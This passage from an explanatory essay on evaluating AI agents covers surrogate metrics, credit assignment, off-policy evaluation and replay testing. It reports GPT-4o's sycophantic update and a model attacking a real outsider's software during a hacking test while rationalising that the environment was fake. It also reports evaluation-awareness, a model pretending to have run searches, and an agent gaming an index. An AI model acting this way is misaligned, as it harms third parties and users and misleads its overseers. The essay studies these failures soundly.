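| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |

The first two come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), and the third from Sigerson and colleagues. In the first, Facebook used a holdout, a randomly chosen group that a company leaves without certain features for months or years. The withheld rules that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages that exist to show advertisements. People without these rules saw slightly more posts for a while, but after two years they were using Facebook less.

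In each case, the version that did better at first seems to have used up something the early metric did not measure, such as people's trust that a notification is worth opening. Bing found a similar pattern when it deliberately made its search results worse. Users at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

It is hard to say how rare such reversals are. The workshop's participants thought that published accounts exaggerate how common they are, since a reversal makes a better story. But few experiments run long enough to reveal one, and companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early. Sigerson and colleagues accept that systematic public evidence is scarce.

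### Applying an index to supply contracts

Some agents already have good early measures. If a customer writes in again within a week, the support agent probably didn't solve the problem. A negotiating agent that signs five-year supply contracts is a harder case. Whether an index can work for it depends on several conditions that platforms can usually assume are met.

Some slow outcomes have no simple early version to measure. A platform can count daily users in the first week as easily as in the twenty-sixth, but a contract's success can't be counted this way early on. The workshop's participants named infrequent, one-time events, new products and radical changes to old products as cases where the simple early version of the outcome does poorly. Other early measures may still work. Travel sites have the same problem with bookings, so they look for other signs that a customer intends to travel.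 For a contract, the vendor could record the price, the share of deliveries that arrive on time in the first six months, and the buyer's own rating of the deal.

The agent version would then have to affect the final outcome only through these measures. Suppose version B gets prices 2% lower than version A by choosing suppliers with weaker finances. Deliveries are equally punctual in the first six months, but in the third year 3 more of every 100 suppliers go bankrupt under B than under A, and each bankruptcy costs the buyer as much as the contract was worth. On a $1 million contract, B saves $20,000 and adds an expected loss of $30,000. The index would show a gain of $20,000, although the expected net result is a loss of $10,000.

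The vendor could correct this by adding the supplier's financial health to the index, and including more early measures generally makes the surrogacy condition more plausible. But the vendor has to think of the right measure before the bankruptcies happen, and supply contracts can go wrong in many ways.

Continued exposure is less of a problem for one-off decisions than for changes to a feed. If the agent signs the contract and has nothing more to do with it, the treatment ends on the day of signing. The problem returns if the agent also manages the contract for five years.

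The older records must also be comparable. Companies have decades of records about contracts that people negotiated, and these are probably the best reason to think that an index for agents is possible. But early signs may mean something different when an agent produces them. If human buyers sign quickly only when they have found no problems, a quick signature predicts a good contract. An agent that signs everything quickly would score well even when its contracts were bad.

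The danger grows when a developer trains the agent to raise the index. One workshop participant described how a platform might notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity goes up, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity. An agent can raise an early measure without improving the later outcome in more ways than a notification schedule can. If the index counts disputes in the first six months, an agent could learn to put contentious terms into clauses that take effect in the seventh month.

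Last, somebody has to check the index against real outcomes. The workshop's participants agreed that this requires some long-run experiments, and that an index works well only for the class of experiments it was learned from. An index learned from notification tests could be very misleading about ranking tests, and even within a class an index goes out of date. The participants preferred to learn indices from experiments because this avoids the hidden common causes in ordinary records, but it requires at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components.

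The vendor with 10,000 customers, who each sign a contract every five years, gets 2,000 contracts a year. Five experiments with two versions each and 400 contracts per version would use 4,000 contracts, or two years' worth. If the results take two more years, an index with five components would be ready after four years. A company with a dozen large decisions a year has too few to build such an index alone.

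An index that passed these tests would reduce the number of cases needed as well as the wait. In Riverside, the index cut the standard error by 35% because it left out variation in the late outcome that was unrelated to the early measures. Achieving the same reduction by adding participants would take 2.4 times as many (1/0.65²). Telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one in negotiations takes 400 decisions per version, and an equally good index would cut that to about 170.

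A poor index has the opposite effect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers tests in which Netflix can see both a sensitive proxy and its real goal, such as whether members keep their subscriptions, but the effect on the goal is usually too small to detect. Chou recommends a weighted average,

Z = aP + (1 − a)Y

where P is the estimated effect on the proxy, Y is the estimated effect on the goal, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The better the proxy, the larger a should be, and the larger the test, the smaller a should be. It follows that a company with a good proxy should run many small tests, while one with a poor proxy should run fewer and larger ones. This is bad news for owners of agents that make strategic decisions, whose proxies are likely to be poor and who seldom have the cases for a large test.

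### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An early measure can also fail when there are plenty of users. ChatGPT had about 500 million a week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

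The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, says the company had compared several candidates. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

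Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the update was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it chose to launch. The release was complete on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. It has since called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block future launches if qualitative evidence warrants it, even when A/B tests look good.

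The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the model behaviour team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway for the sake of engagement. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to test users' behaviour than to its experts' judgment.

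Daily return was a plausible metric for OpenAI to use, since it is close to the visits per user that Kohavi and Longbotham recommend for Bing. But people return to services that flatter them as well as to services that help them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when those actions were deceptive or illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more inclined to return. If the late outcome is whether users are better off, these early measures moved in the opposite direction, and a larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong version.

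One episode can't show that expert unease is generally a better guide than an A/B test. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The company was also lucky that sycophancy is easy to see in a conversation and that users complained within days. If an agent gave overly favourable contracts to suppliers who had flattered it, people might not notice for years.

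### Evidence about a version eight releases old

Even a valid long-run experiment may produce results too late to be useful. Suppose a vendor releases a new agent version every three months, and it takes two years to tell how good a contract is. Version 1 signs contracts during its first three months. The owner gets the first results from those contracts in month 24, when version 9 comes out, and the last in month 27, when version 10 comes out.

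The number of releases in between is the delay of the outcome divided by the time between releases:

| New version every | Outcome known after | Releases in between |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 hour | less than 1 |
| 3 months | 2 months | less than 1 |
| 3 months | 2 years | 8 |
| 3 months | 5 years | 20 |
| 5 hours | 2 years | about 3,500 |

The first row resembles Cursor's coding agent, whose developers expect feedback to become less frequent as its tasks get longer. Three months is a plausible assumption, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks.

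How useful the old evidence is depends on how much of a version's quality later versions keep. Suppose version 1 succeeded 10 percentage points more often than a rival product, and each release keeps a hypothetical 90% of the previous version's lead. After eight releases, 43% of the lead (0.9⁸) is left, so the owner should expect version 9 to be ahead by 4.3 points. If each release keeps only 70%, the expected lead is 0.6 points and the experiment's result is of little use. To estimate the real percentage, an owner would need results from several successive versions, and these arrive just as late.

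Keeping version 1 until its results are in would make the evidence relevant again, but that evidence might show only that version 1 is better than a rival that nobody sells any more.

Some of what the owner learns about one version still applies to later ones. Faults often carry over because successive versions share much of their training. When OpenAI withdrew its April update to GPT-4o, it went back to a March version that, according to The Decoder, also had problems with sycophancy. An owner who finds a fault in version 1 therefore has good reason to look for it in version 9, and can test for it in every later release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

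Knowledge about contracts stays useful longer than knowledge about agents. If version 1's results show that suppliers with heavy debts tend to fail in the third year, the owner can use that fact about suppliers to judge what version 9 signs today. Outcomes that come too late to choose between versions can therefore still improve the index used to choose between them. But this works only as long as the new version's contracts resemble the old ones. Version 9 may choose suppliers with little debt whose owners are about to retire, and version 1's record would contain no evidence of that risk.

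An owner can also ask whether to delegate to agents at all, a question that doesn't change with each release. A large buyer, or a vendor with willing customers, could leave a random tenth of contracts to human negotiators and give the rest to whichever agent version is current. After some years, the owner could compare the two groups to see whether the changing series of agents had done better than people. Platforms run holdouts of this kind, in which one group receives every update as it comes. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the long-term effects of the individual updates as an open problem. The owner could therefore use such a holdout to decide whether to keep delegating, but not to choose the next version.

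## Unclear causes: tracing a result back to a decision

Suppose an agent signed a five-year supply contract, and the supplier went bankrupt in the third year. The owner finally has a result but still doesn't know what caused it. Another version of the agent might have chosen a better supplier. The loss might have come from one of the agent's many steps, such as a careless reading of the supplier's accounts, or it might have happened whatever the agent did. An A/B test compares versions only on average, so it can't explain a particular loss or identify the step that caused it.

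### What a comparison of versions leaves open

Suppose a vendor randomly assigns 1,000 contracts to each of two versions of an AI agent. Suppliers go bankrupt in 40 of version B's contracts and 30 of version A's. If we ignore chance, B raises the bankruptcy rate by one percentage point. But a customer who lost a supplier under B may want to know whether A would have avoided that loss.

Perhaps 30 of B's 40 bankruptcies would also have happened under A, and B caused the other 10. Or perhaps the two versions fail on entirely different contracts, so B caused all 40 but prevented 30 that A would have caused. The data fit both explanations, and even a million contracts would not show which is right, because only one version can sign each contract.

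An owner who only needs to choose a version can ignore this, since A has fewer bankruptcies in both stories. It matters more to an owner who wants to fix the agent, or to learn from the one large contract the company signed this year.

Sometimes the cause of a single result is obvious. If the owner sees in the log that an agent misread 1,000 chairs as 10,000 and ordered the larger number, the owner can explain the surplus without a control group. Every step from the action to the result is visible, and hardly anything else could have caused it. But a supplier's bankruptcy in the third year has many possible causes, including debts the agent overlooked, a recession, a fire, and the buyer's late payments.

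### Dividing credit among many steps

Whenever developers train an agent, they have to work out which of its steps led to the result, a problem they call credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it. Agents that fix bugs in real software take between 20 and more than 100 turns, and in one setup they averaged about 64. A turn is one response from the model followed by whatever its tools return. At the end, the developer may learn only whether the bug is fixed.

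The simplest approach gives every step in an attempt the same credit. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a training procedure in which an agent attempts the same task several times and receives a reward for each attempt. The basic version credits each step with the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so every step in a successful attempt gets +0.75 and every step in a failed one gets −0.25. A bad tool call in a successful attempt gets +0.75 even if it nearly made the attempt fail, and sixty sensible steps after a fatal mistake get −0.25 each.

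Crediting each step with the run's result can still work if there are enough attempts. A harmful call turns up more often in failures than in successes, so its average credit falls below zero. But if one choice in a run raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, detecting the difference takes about 400 attempts with each option, as with the negotiating agents. Checking all 64 steps at the 5% significance level would also flag about three that make no difference. A developer can run thousands of attempts in a simulator, but a company that negotiates ten contracts a year can't collect enough.

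A more direct method is to return to the moment before a step, take a different action, and let the run continue. Zhang proves that the average difference between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect if the developer restores everything that matters and continues both branches under the same rules. The restored state must include files, databases and web sessions that the agent can't see. The estimated effect also depends on which alternative action the developer chooses. Asking a supplier for a lower price may be better than accepting the first offer but worse than calling a second supplier.

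Without such a restoration, the records may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a negotiating agent is firm with half of its suppliers and gentle with the other half, depending on an attachment that the log doesn't keep. Every negotiation succeeds. Perhaps firmness works on everyone, while gentleness works only on the suppliers who received it. Being firm with everyone would then always succeed, and being gentle with everyone would succeed half the time. Or perhaps it is the other way round. Both possibilities produce the same log, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. Zhang uses an example with this structure to show that missing information can make credit impossible to determine, however many records there are.

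### Feedback on single steps

Some recent methods give an agent feedback on particular steps. Cursor describes using one to train Composer 2.5, the coding model mentioned earlier. In a run with hundreds of tool calls, the model may call a tool that doesn't exist, get a "Tool not found" error, and carry on. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so training on that reward hardly discourages it.

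Cursor instead inserts a hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, at the turn where the mistake happened. The hint makes the model less likely to call the missing tool and more likely to call a valid one. Cursor then trains the model to move towards these new probabilities without the hint, on that turn only, while continuing to train it on the result of the whole run. The company used this method for several behaviours, including coding style and how the model communicates.

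This is an efficient way to correct a known mistake, but it doesn't identify which step caused a bad result. A person or program has to work out what the model should have done before writing the hint, which is easy when a tool is missing but hard when the model chose a supplier that went bankrupt three years later.

Other methods estimate the value of each step from the results of many runs. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a second model, called a critic, to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent will succeed. The method credits each step with the change in that prediction. For example, if finding the right file raises the predicted chance of success from 40% to 55%, that step gets 15 percentage points of credit. The paper reports that a critic can predict overall results well and still be bad at ranking individual actions, especially those far from the end of a run. The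 method therefore gives the critic less influence when its predictions are less reliable.

*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, that a run may fail after a good step because of a later mistake or bad luck. It shrinks the credit for each step according to how much of the variation in results comes from the action itself. If the action accounts for a fifth of the variance, the step keeps a fifth of its estimated credit. This resembles partial pooling between customers. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes credit for the step with credit for the whole run, in proportions that depend on how unlikely the model's own output was at that step.

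Some methods compare runs that pass through the same situation and then diverge. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) points out that runs may rarely share a situation in long tasks, and compares progress between milestones instead. For example, an agent that has to heat an egg and put it on a table might get separate credit for finding the egg and for heating it.

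These methods improved agents' success rates on tasks such as ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In both, the result is known within minutes and the agent can try again as often as the developer likes. The methods make better use of results that are already plentiful.

When an agent signs a contract only once, there is no group of attempts to compare. A critic could still assign credit to the agent's steps, but only by predicting success from what happened in other contracts, so the credit would have the same weaknesses as a surrogate index. A language model could also read the finished record and estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang warns that such a judgement depends on the model that makes it, and that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from a real contribution.

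### Judging a new version from old records

An owner with thousands of records from version A may hope to use them to estimate how version B would have done, without letting B act. This is called off-policy evaluation, where "policy" means an agent's rule for choosing actions. It would be very useful for risky decisions, since B could do no harm during the test.

The basic method is importance sampling, which also helps to estimate rare failures of language models. Suppose version A offers suppliers faster payment in 20% of negotiations, and B would do so in 60%. In A's records, negotiations with the offer saved $10,000 on average and those without it saved $6,000, so A's average was $6,800. To imitate B, the owner counts each record with the offer 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and each record without it 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. The estimate for B is

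0.2 × 3 × $10,000 + 0.8 × 0.5 × $6,000 = $8,400

This requires A to have sometimes done whatever B would do. If A never settles lawsuits, its records contain no information about how B's settlements would turn out. The owner also needs to know how likely A was to take each action. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that these probabilities are often unavailable, for example because the vendor keeps the model behind a closed interface or has deleted the old version.

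Runs with many steps create a worse problem. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the world's responses to them. The responses have the same probabilities whichever version is acting, so they cancel when the owner divides one product by the other. The weight for a run of H steps is therefore

W = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H

where ρₜ is the probability that B would take the action at step t, divided by the probability that A would. To estimate B's average result, the owner multiplies each run's result by its weight and takes the average.

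Suppose each step offers two options. A chooses each half the time, while B chooses one of them 75% of the time. The ratio is then 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 or 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, with equal chance in A's records. Its average is 1, so the estimate is right on average. But its average square is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25. If the steps are independent, the squares multiply too, and the average squared weight is 1.25^H:

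| Steps in the run | Average squared weight | What 100,000 records of A are worth, in runs of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 10,700 |
| 20 | 87 | 1,150 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | almost nothing |

The last column divides 100,000 by the average squared weight because the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to that average. With 50 steps, the owner learns about as much from 100,000 records as from watching B once or twice.

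This happens because nearly all records have weights close to zero. A typical 50-step run contains 25 steps that B favours and 25 that it doesn't, so its weight is (1.5 × 0.5)^25, or about 0.0008. The average weight is still 1 because a few extremely rare runs have weights of up to 640 million. A realistic set of records will probably contain none of the runs with the largest weights.

Real agents can differ much more than this. Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested off-policy evaluation on four sets of tasks, including WebShop and ALFWorld, and found that the weights ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They also measured the correlation between the agents' estimated and real performance rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a reversed order. For importance sampling, the correlation averaged −0.61, which is worse than guessing.

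### Correcting a prediction instead of a result

Statisticians have worked on this problem for a long time. One reply is to predict the result first and apply the weight only to the prediction's error. For a single step, this doubly robust estimator is

predicted result for B + ρ × (actual result − predicted result for the action taken)

If the prediction was $9,500 and the actual saving was $10,000, the weight of 3 multiplies the $500 error instead of the full $10,000. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended it to many steps by making the same correction at each one. The extended method was much more accurate than importance sampling on standard test problems, such as driving an underpowered car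 up a hill.

But Jiang and Li also proved a limit for agents that never return to the same situation. In that case, every unbiased estimator has a variance of at least

the sum over all steps t of the average of (ρ₁ × … × ρₜ₋₁)² × Vₜ

Here Vₜ measures how much chance events at step t change the owner's expected result. Even perfect predictions of the average result don't remove the squared weights, which still grow exponentially in the earlier example. The limit is harmless only if chance has very little effect after the first few steps, which is not true of a five-year contract.

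An estimator may avoid the limit by accepting some bias, for instance by relying on a model of how the world responds. Whether this helps depends on the model, and Jiang and Li point out that the owner usually can't measure the resulting bias.

### Why situations have to recur

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes a better method for agents that keep returning to the same situations. It weights each situation by how often the two versions visit it, instead of weighting whole runs.

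They illustrate this with an agent that walks around a circle. Suppose the old version steps clockwise 75% of the time and the new one steps anticlockwise 75% of the time. The ratio for a clockwise step is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and for an anticlockwise step it is 3. The average squared ratio is 0.75 × (1/3)² + 0.25 × 3² = 2.33. After ten steps, the average squared weight for the whole run is about 4,800.

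Yet in the long run, both versions visit every point on the circle equally often. How the agent reached a point doesn't matter for estimating the reward from a step there, so the owner can use the ratio for that step alone. The average squared weight then stays at 2.33 however long the walk lasts.

The gain can be large. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews methods of this kind for problems with a limited number of situations. The squared error of the best ones grows with H², the square of the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies that error by 25, whereas the average squared weight in the earlier table rises about 7,500-fold. An agent that manages a warehouse might benefit from these methods because it sees similar stock levels and orders every week.

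These methods require that the old version has visited every situation the new one would visit, and that the rules of the environment stay fairly constant. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that one sufficiently long record can be enough if the rules never change and the present situation contains everything relevant to the future. If the rules change over time, the paper shows that reliable evaluation over an unlimited horizon is possible only when the two versions behave much alike. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that even with constant rules, the newer weights don't always help in runs of limited length.

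A company that buys another doesn't return to the situation it was in before, because its debts, staff and competitors have all changed. The owner could treat two acquisitions as the same situation if the targets have similar sizes, debts and industries, but this brings back the reference class problem.

Language-model agents add a further difficulty because their next action can depend on everything earlier in the run. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, prove that evaluating such agents is hard in several settings where the records show only part of the true situation, and that building a model of the environment avoids some of the difficulty.

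Liu, Xiong and colleagues take this route. They train a model on old records to predict what an agent will see after each action, then let the new agent act inside the model. The resulting performance estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real performance, compared with −0.15 for the doubly robust method. This is encouraging, but most comparisons ranked just five variants of one agent, which differed in how often they acted at random. Telling a competent agent from one that acts at random is much easier than choosing between two competent ones. The model also had to learn from many runs in the same kind of environment, and one acquisition supplies only a single run.

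### When one decision changes the result of another

Agents that buy, sell or negotiate can affect one another's results, much as bidders in an auction do. Statisticians call this interference.

Suppose 100 companies each need one unit of a scarce part. A supplier has 50 units at $90, and the other 50 cost $110. If all the companies use version A of a purchasing agent, they pay $100 on average. A vendor then gives version B to a random half of them. B orders faster, so its 50 customers get all the $90 units, while A's customers pay $110. In the test, B appears to save $20 per unit. But when the vendor gives B to everyone, the average price is $100 again.

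The random assignment was perfect, but B's gain came entirely from the control group's loss. Competitors can cause a similar error. If B bids aggressively and a competitor responds by raising its own bids everywhere, A's customers pay more too, so comparing A with B understates the damage B did.

One remedy is to assign whole groups to a version, choosing groups that have little contact with one another. This is called a cluster design, and Instagram's tests that switched whole countries are an example. The vendor could give B to every company in some regional markets and A to every company in others. But companies in one market share the same suppliers and the same local economy, so their results are alike. If each market has m companies and the correlation between results in the same market is r, then n companies provide about as much information as

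n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Take 100,000 companies in 20 markets, with m = 5,000 and r = 0.01. The effective sample is 100,000/51, or about 2,000. Ten times as many companies in the same 20 markets would add almost nothing, because the effective sample can't exceed 20/r. With r = 0.05 it is only about 400, which is half of what the vendor needs to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one.

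If all the companies buy from the same few suppliers, they form a single market that the vendor can't divide. The vendor can instead run a switchback experiment, which changes the version for the whole market at random times. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a taxi platform that compares fares of $2 and $2.20 per mile. The platform divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and flips a coin for each block, so its 20,000 results come from only 20 independent assignments.

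Effects can also carry over from one block to the next, because drivers may still be where the previous fare sent them. If the effect lasts for 200 requests, the platform can ignore the first 200 in each block. If it lasts for 1,500, a single block is too short. The platform could then use Liu and Zhong's method to join neighbouring blocks into ten pairs and keep only the pairs in which both blocks had the same fare. On average, five would remain. Coin flips can assign two fares to five pairs in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 3%. Testing for effects in either direction doubles this to about 6%, so no result can reach the usual 5% threshold.

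Running an experiment longer reduces its error, but carryover slows the improvement. Hu and Wager (2022) show in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* that when the influence of the past fades steadily, the error of a standard switchback falls with the cube root of the experiment's length instead of the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as long instead of four. Ignoring a well-chosen length of time at the start of each block recovers most of the loss.

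Switchbacks could suit an agent that sets prices or dispatches drivers in a market that settles within hours. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution when carryover is large, switching is expensive, or the system changes quickly. Five-year supply contracts can have all of these problems. Each block would have to last more than five years for the old contracts to expire, so 20 blocks would take over a century. Even blocks that long might not work for acquisitions, because buying a competitor can change the market permanently.

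## Running the same decision many times

An owner can give an AI agent the same decision a thousand times and count how often it makes each choice. Each run can use a fresh copy of the agent, which remembers only what the owner gives it, whereas a chief executive who hears the same proposal on Monday and again on Tuesday remembers Monday's answer. The owner still can't rerun the market to see how a contract would have turned out with another supplier.

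### A thousand copies and one choice

A replay runs the same decision many times. The owner saves everything the agent had available just before the decision: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it had read and the replies from its tools. A program loads this record into a new copy of the same agent version and lets it continue. The copy's tools are imitations, so if it signs a contract or sends a payment, nothing happens outside the test. A reviewer, often another AI model, notes which action the copy chose. The program then discards the copy and starts the next one. Copies can choose differently because language models pick their words partly at random.

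Suppose 30 of 1,000 copies pay an invoice from a stranger. The estimated rate of this harmful choice is 3%, and its standard error is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.0054

or about half a percentage point. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 3%, which is roughly 2% to 4%.

Replays can also compare two versions of an agent. By the usual sample-size rule, telling a 3% rate from a 1% rate takes about 780 decisions per version. An agent that makes five real acquisitions a year would need more than 150 years to make that many, but a computer can run 780 replays in parallel. If each replay costs $100, the comparison costs about $157,000. That is far too much for a refund agent but very little for an agent that could lose $100 million on one purchase, and A/B tests are least practical for agents of the second kind.

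A replay measures how often the agent chooses an action. If 970 of 1,000 copies buy the same company, the agent's decision to buy was no fluke. The owner could also remove the company's debts from the record and run the copies again. If more copies then buy, the debts matter to the choice. But all 1,000 copies read the same accounts, so their agreement doesn't show whether the purchase will make money.

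The interval of 2% to 4% also applies only to the recorded situation. Suppose an agent makes a harmful choice 60% of the time in one situation out of 20, and never in the other 19. Its average rate is 3%, but an owner who picks one situation at random and replays it 1,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful choices. Replaying many situations a few times each gives a better estimate of the average.

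### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network. The model attacked a software project outside the exercise, maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then used replays to find out why the model did this.

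A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the system occasionally replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, added clarifications to it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model, which had no internet access, simulated the tools' replies. The clarifications suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers added between 0 and 16 of them, in steps of two, and ran 25 replays at each of the nine levels, or 225 per model. Separately, they asked the model at the same point whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the task's scope.

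With about four clarifications of the facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared a further one, in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, the count fell to 3 out of 25. With so few replays, the true rate after this instruction could be from about 3% to 31%, but the fall is much too large to be chance.

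An A/B test of two agent versions could not have shown this. The result is also a reason not to rely only on asking an agent what it would do. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

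Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model carry on. In 12% of its answers, it treated its clock showing 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although it really was 2026. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but could not confirm this because they had no access to the training data.

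The measured rate of bad behavior depends on where the replays start. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of the 43 original runs, or 21%. In the replays, which began when the model was already about to act, the rate was 100%. Replays should start at the beginning of the task to measure how often an agent gets into trouble, and late in the task to test whether a late warning would stop it.

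To find out whether the incident was a one-off, AISI also built 100 different simulated scenarios in which a model has a hacking exercise to solve and could attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model got as far as attempting to deliver the attack:

| Model | Runs | Attempted an attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
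| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, the two models at the bottom, never attacked, but probably for different reasons. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly objected that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore have attacked. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also more often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

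### Replaying a whole deployment

AISI's replays put one situation in front of a model many times, whereas OpenAI has put a new model into a very large number of situations once each. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then measured the real rate with the same grader once the model was in use.

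The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For one release, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. OpenAI's usual alternative to simulation is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts on the same kinds of misbehaviour.

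For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, because many rates barely moved. But for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change.

The worst forecast was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations in the simulation. The large errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would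 have been a factor of about 2.5.

A sample of this size is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has a 90% chance of containing none. Methods that forecast rare failures from the riskiest queries could help, but only if the old conversations contain the kind of situation that triggers the failure.

Few owners have a million conversations, but many have records of past decisions. A company that has bought 60 others could put an agent at the start of each of those decisions and run each one a hundred times. The company would learn how the agent tends to choose across a range of real cases, but not how those choices would have worked out, except where the agent did what the company had done.

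### Simulated customers

An owner who wants to predict an action's effects without taking it has to simulate the people it would affect. Several groups have tested whether language models can simulate the users in an ordinary A/B test. This should be an easy case, since the outcome is usually a click and the simulations can be checked against thousands of old tests.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 comparisons from past marketing tests at a large online shop. For each comparison, they created 1,000 simulated customers, each modelled on a real customer who had taken part. They showed each one both versions of a banner and asked whether that person would click. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time.

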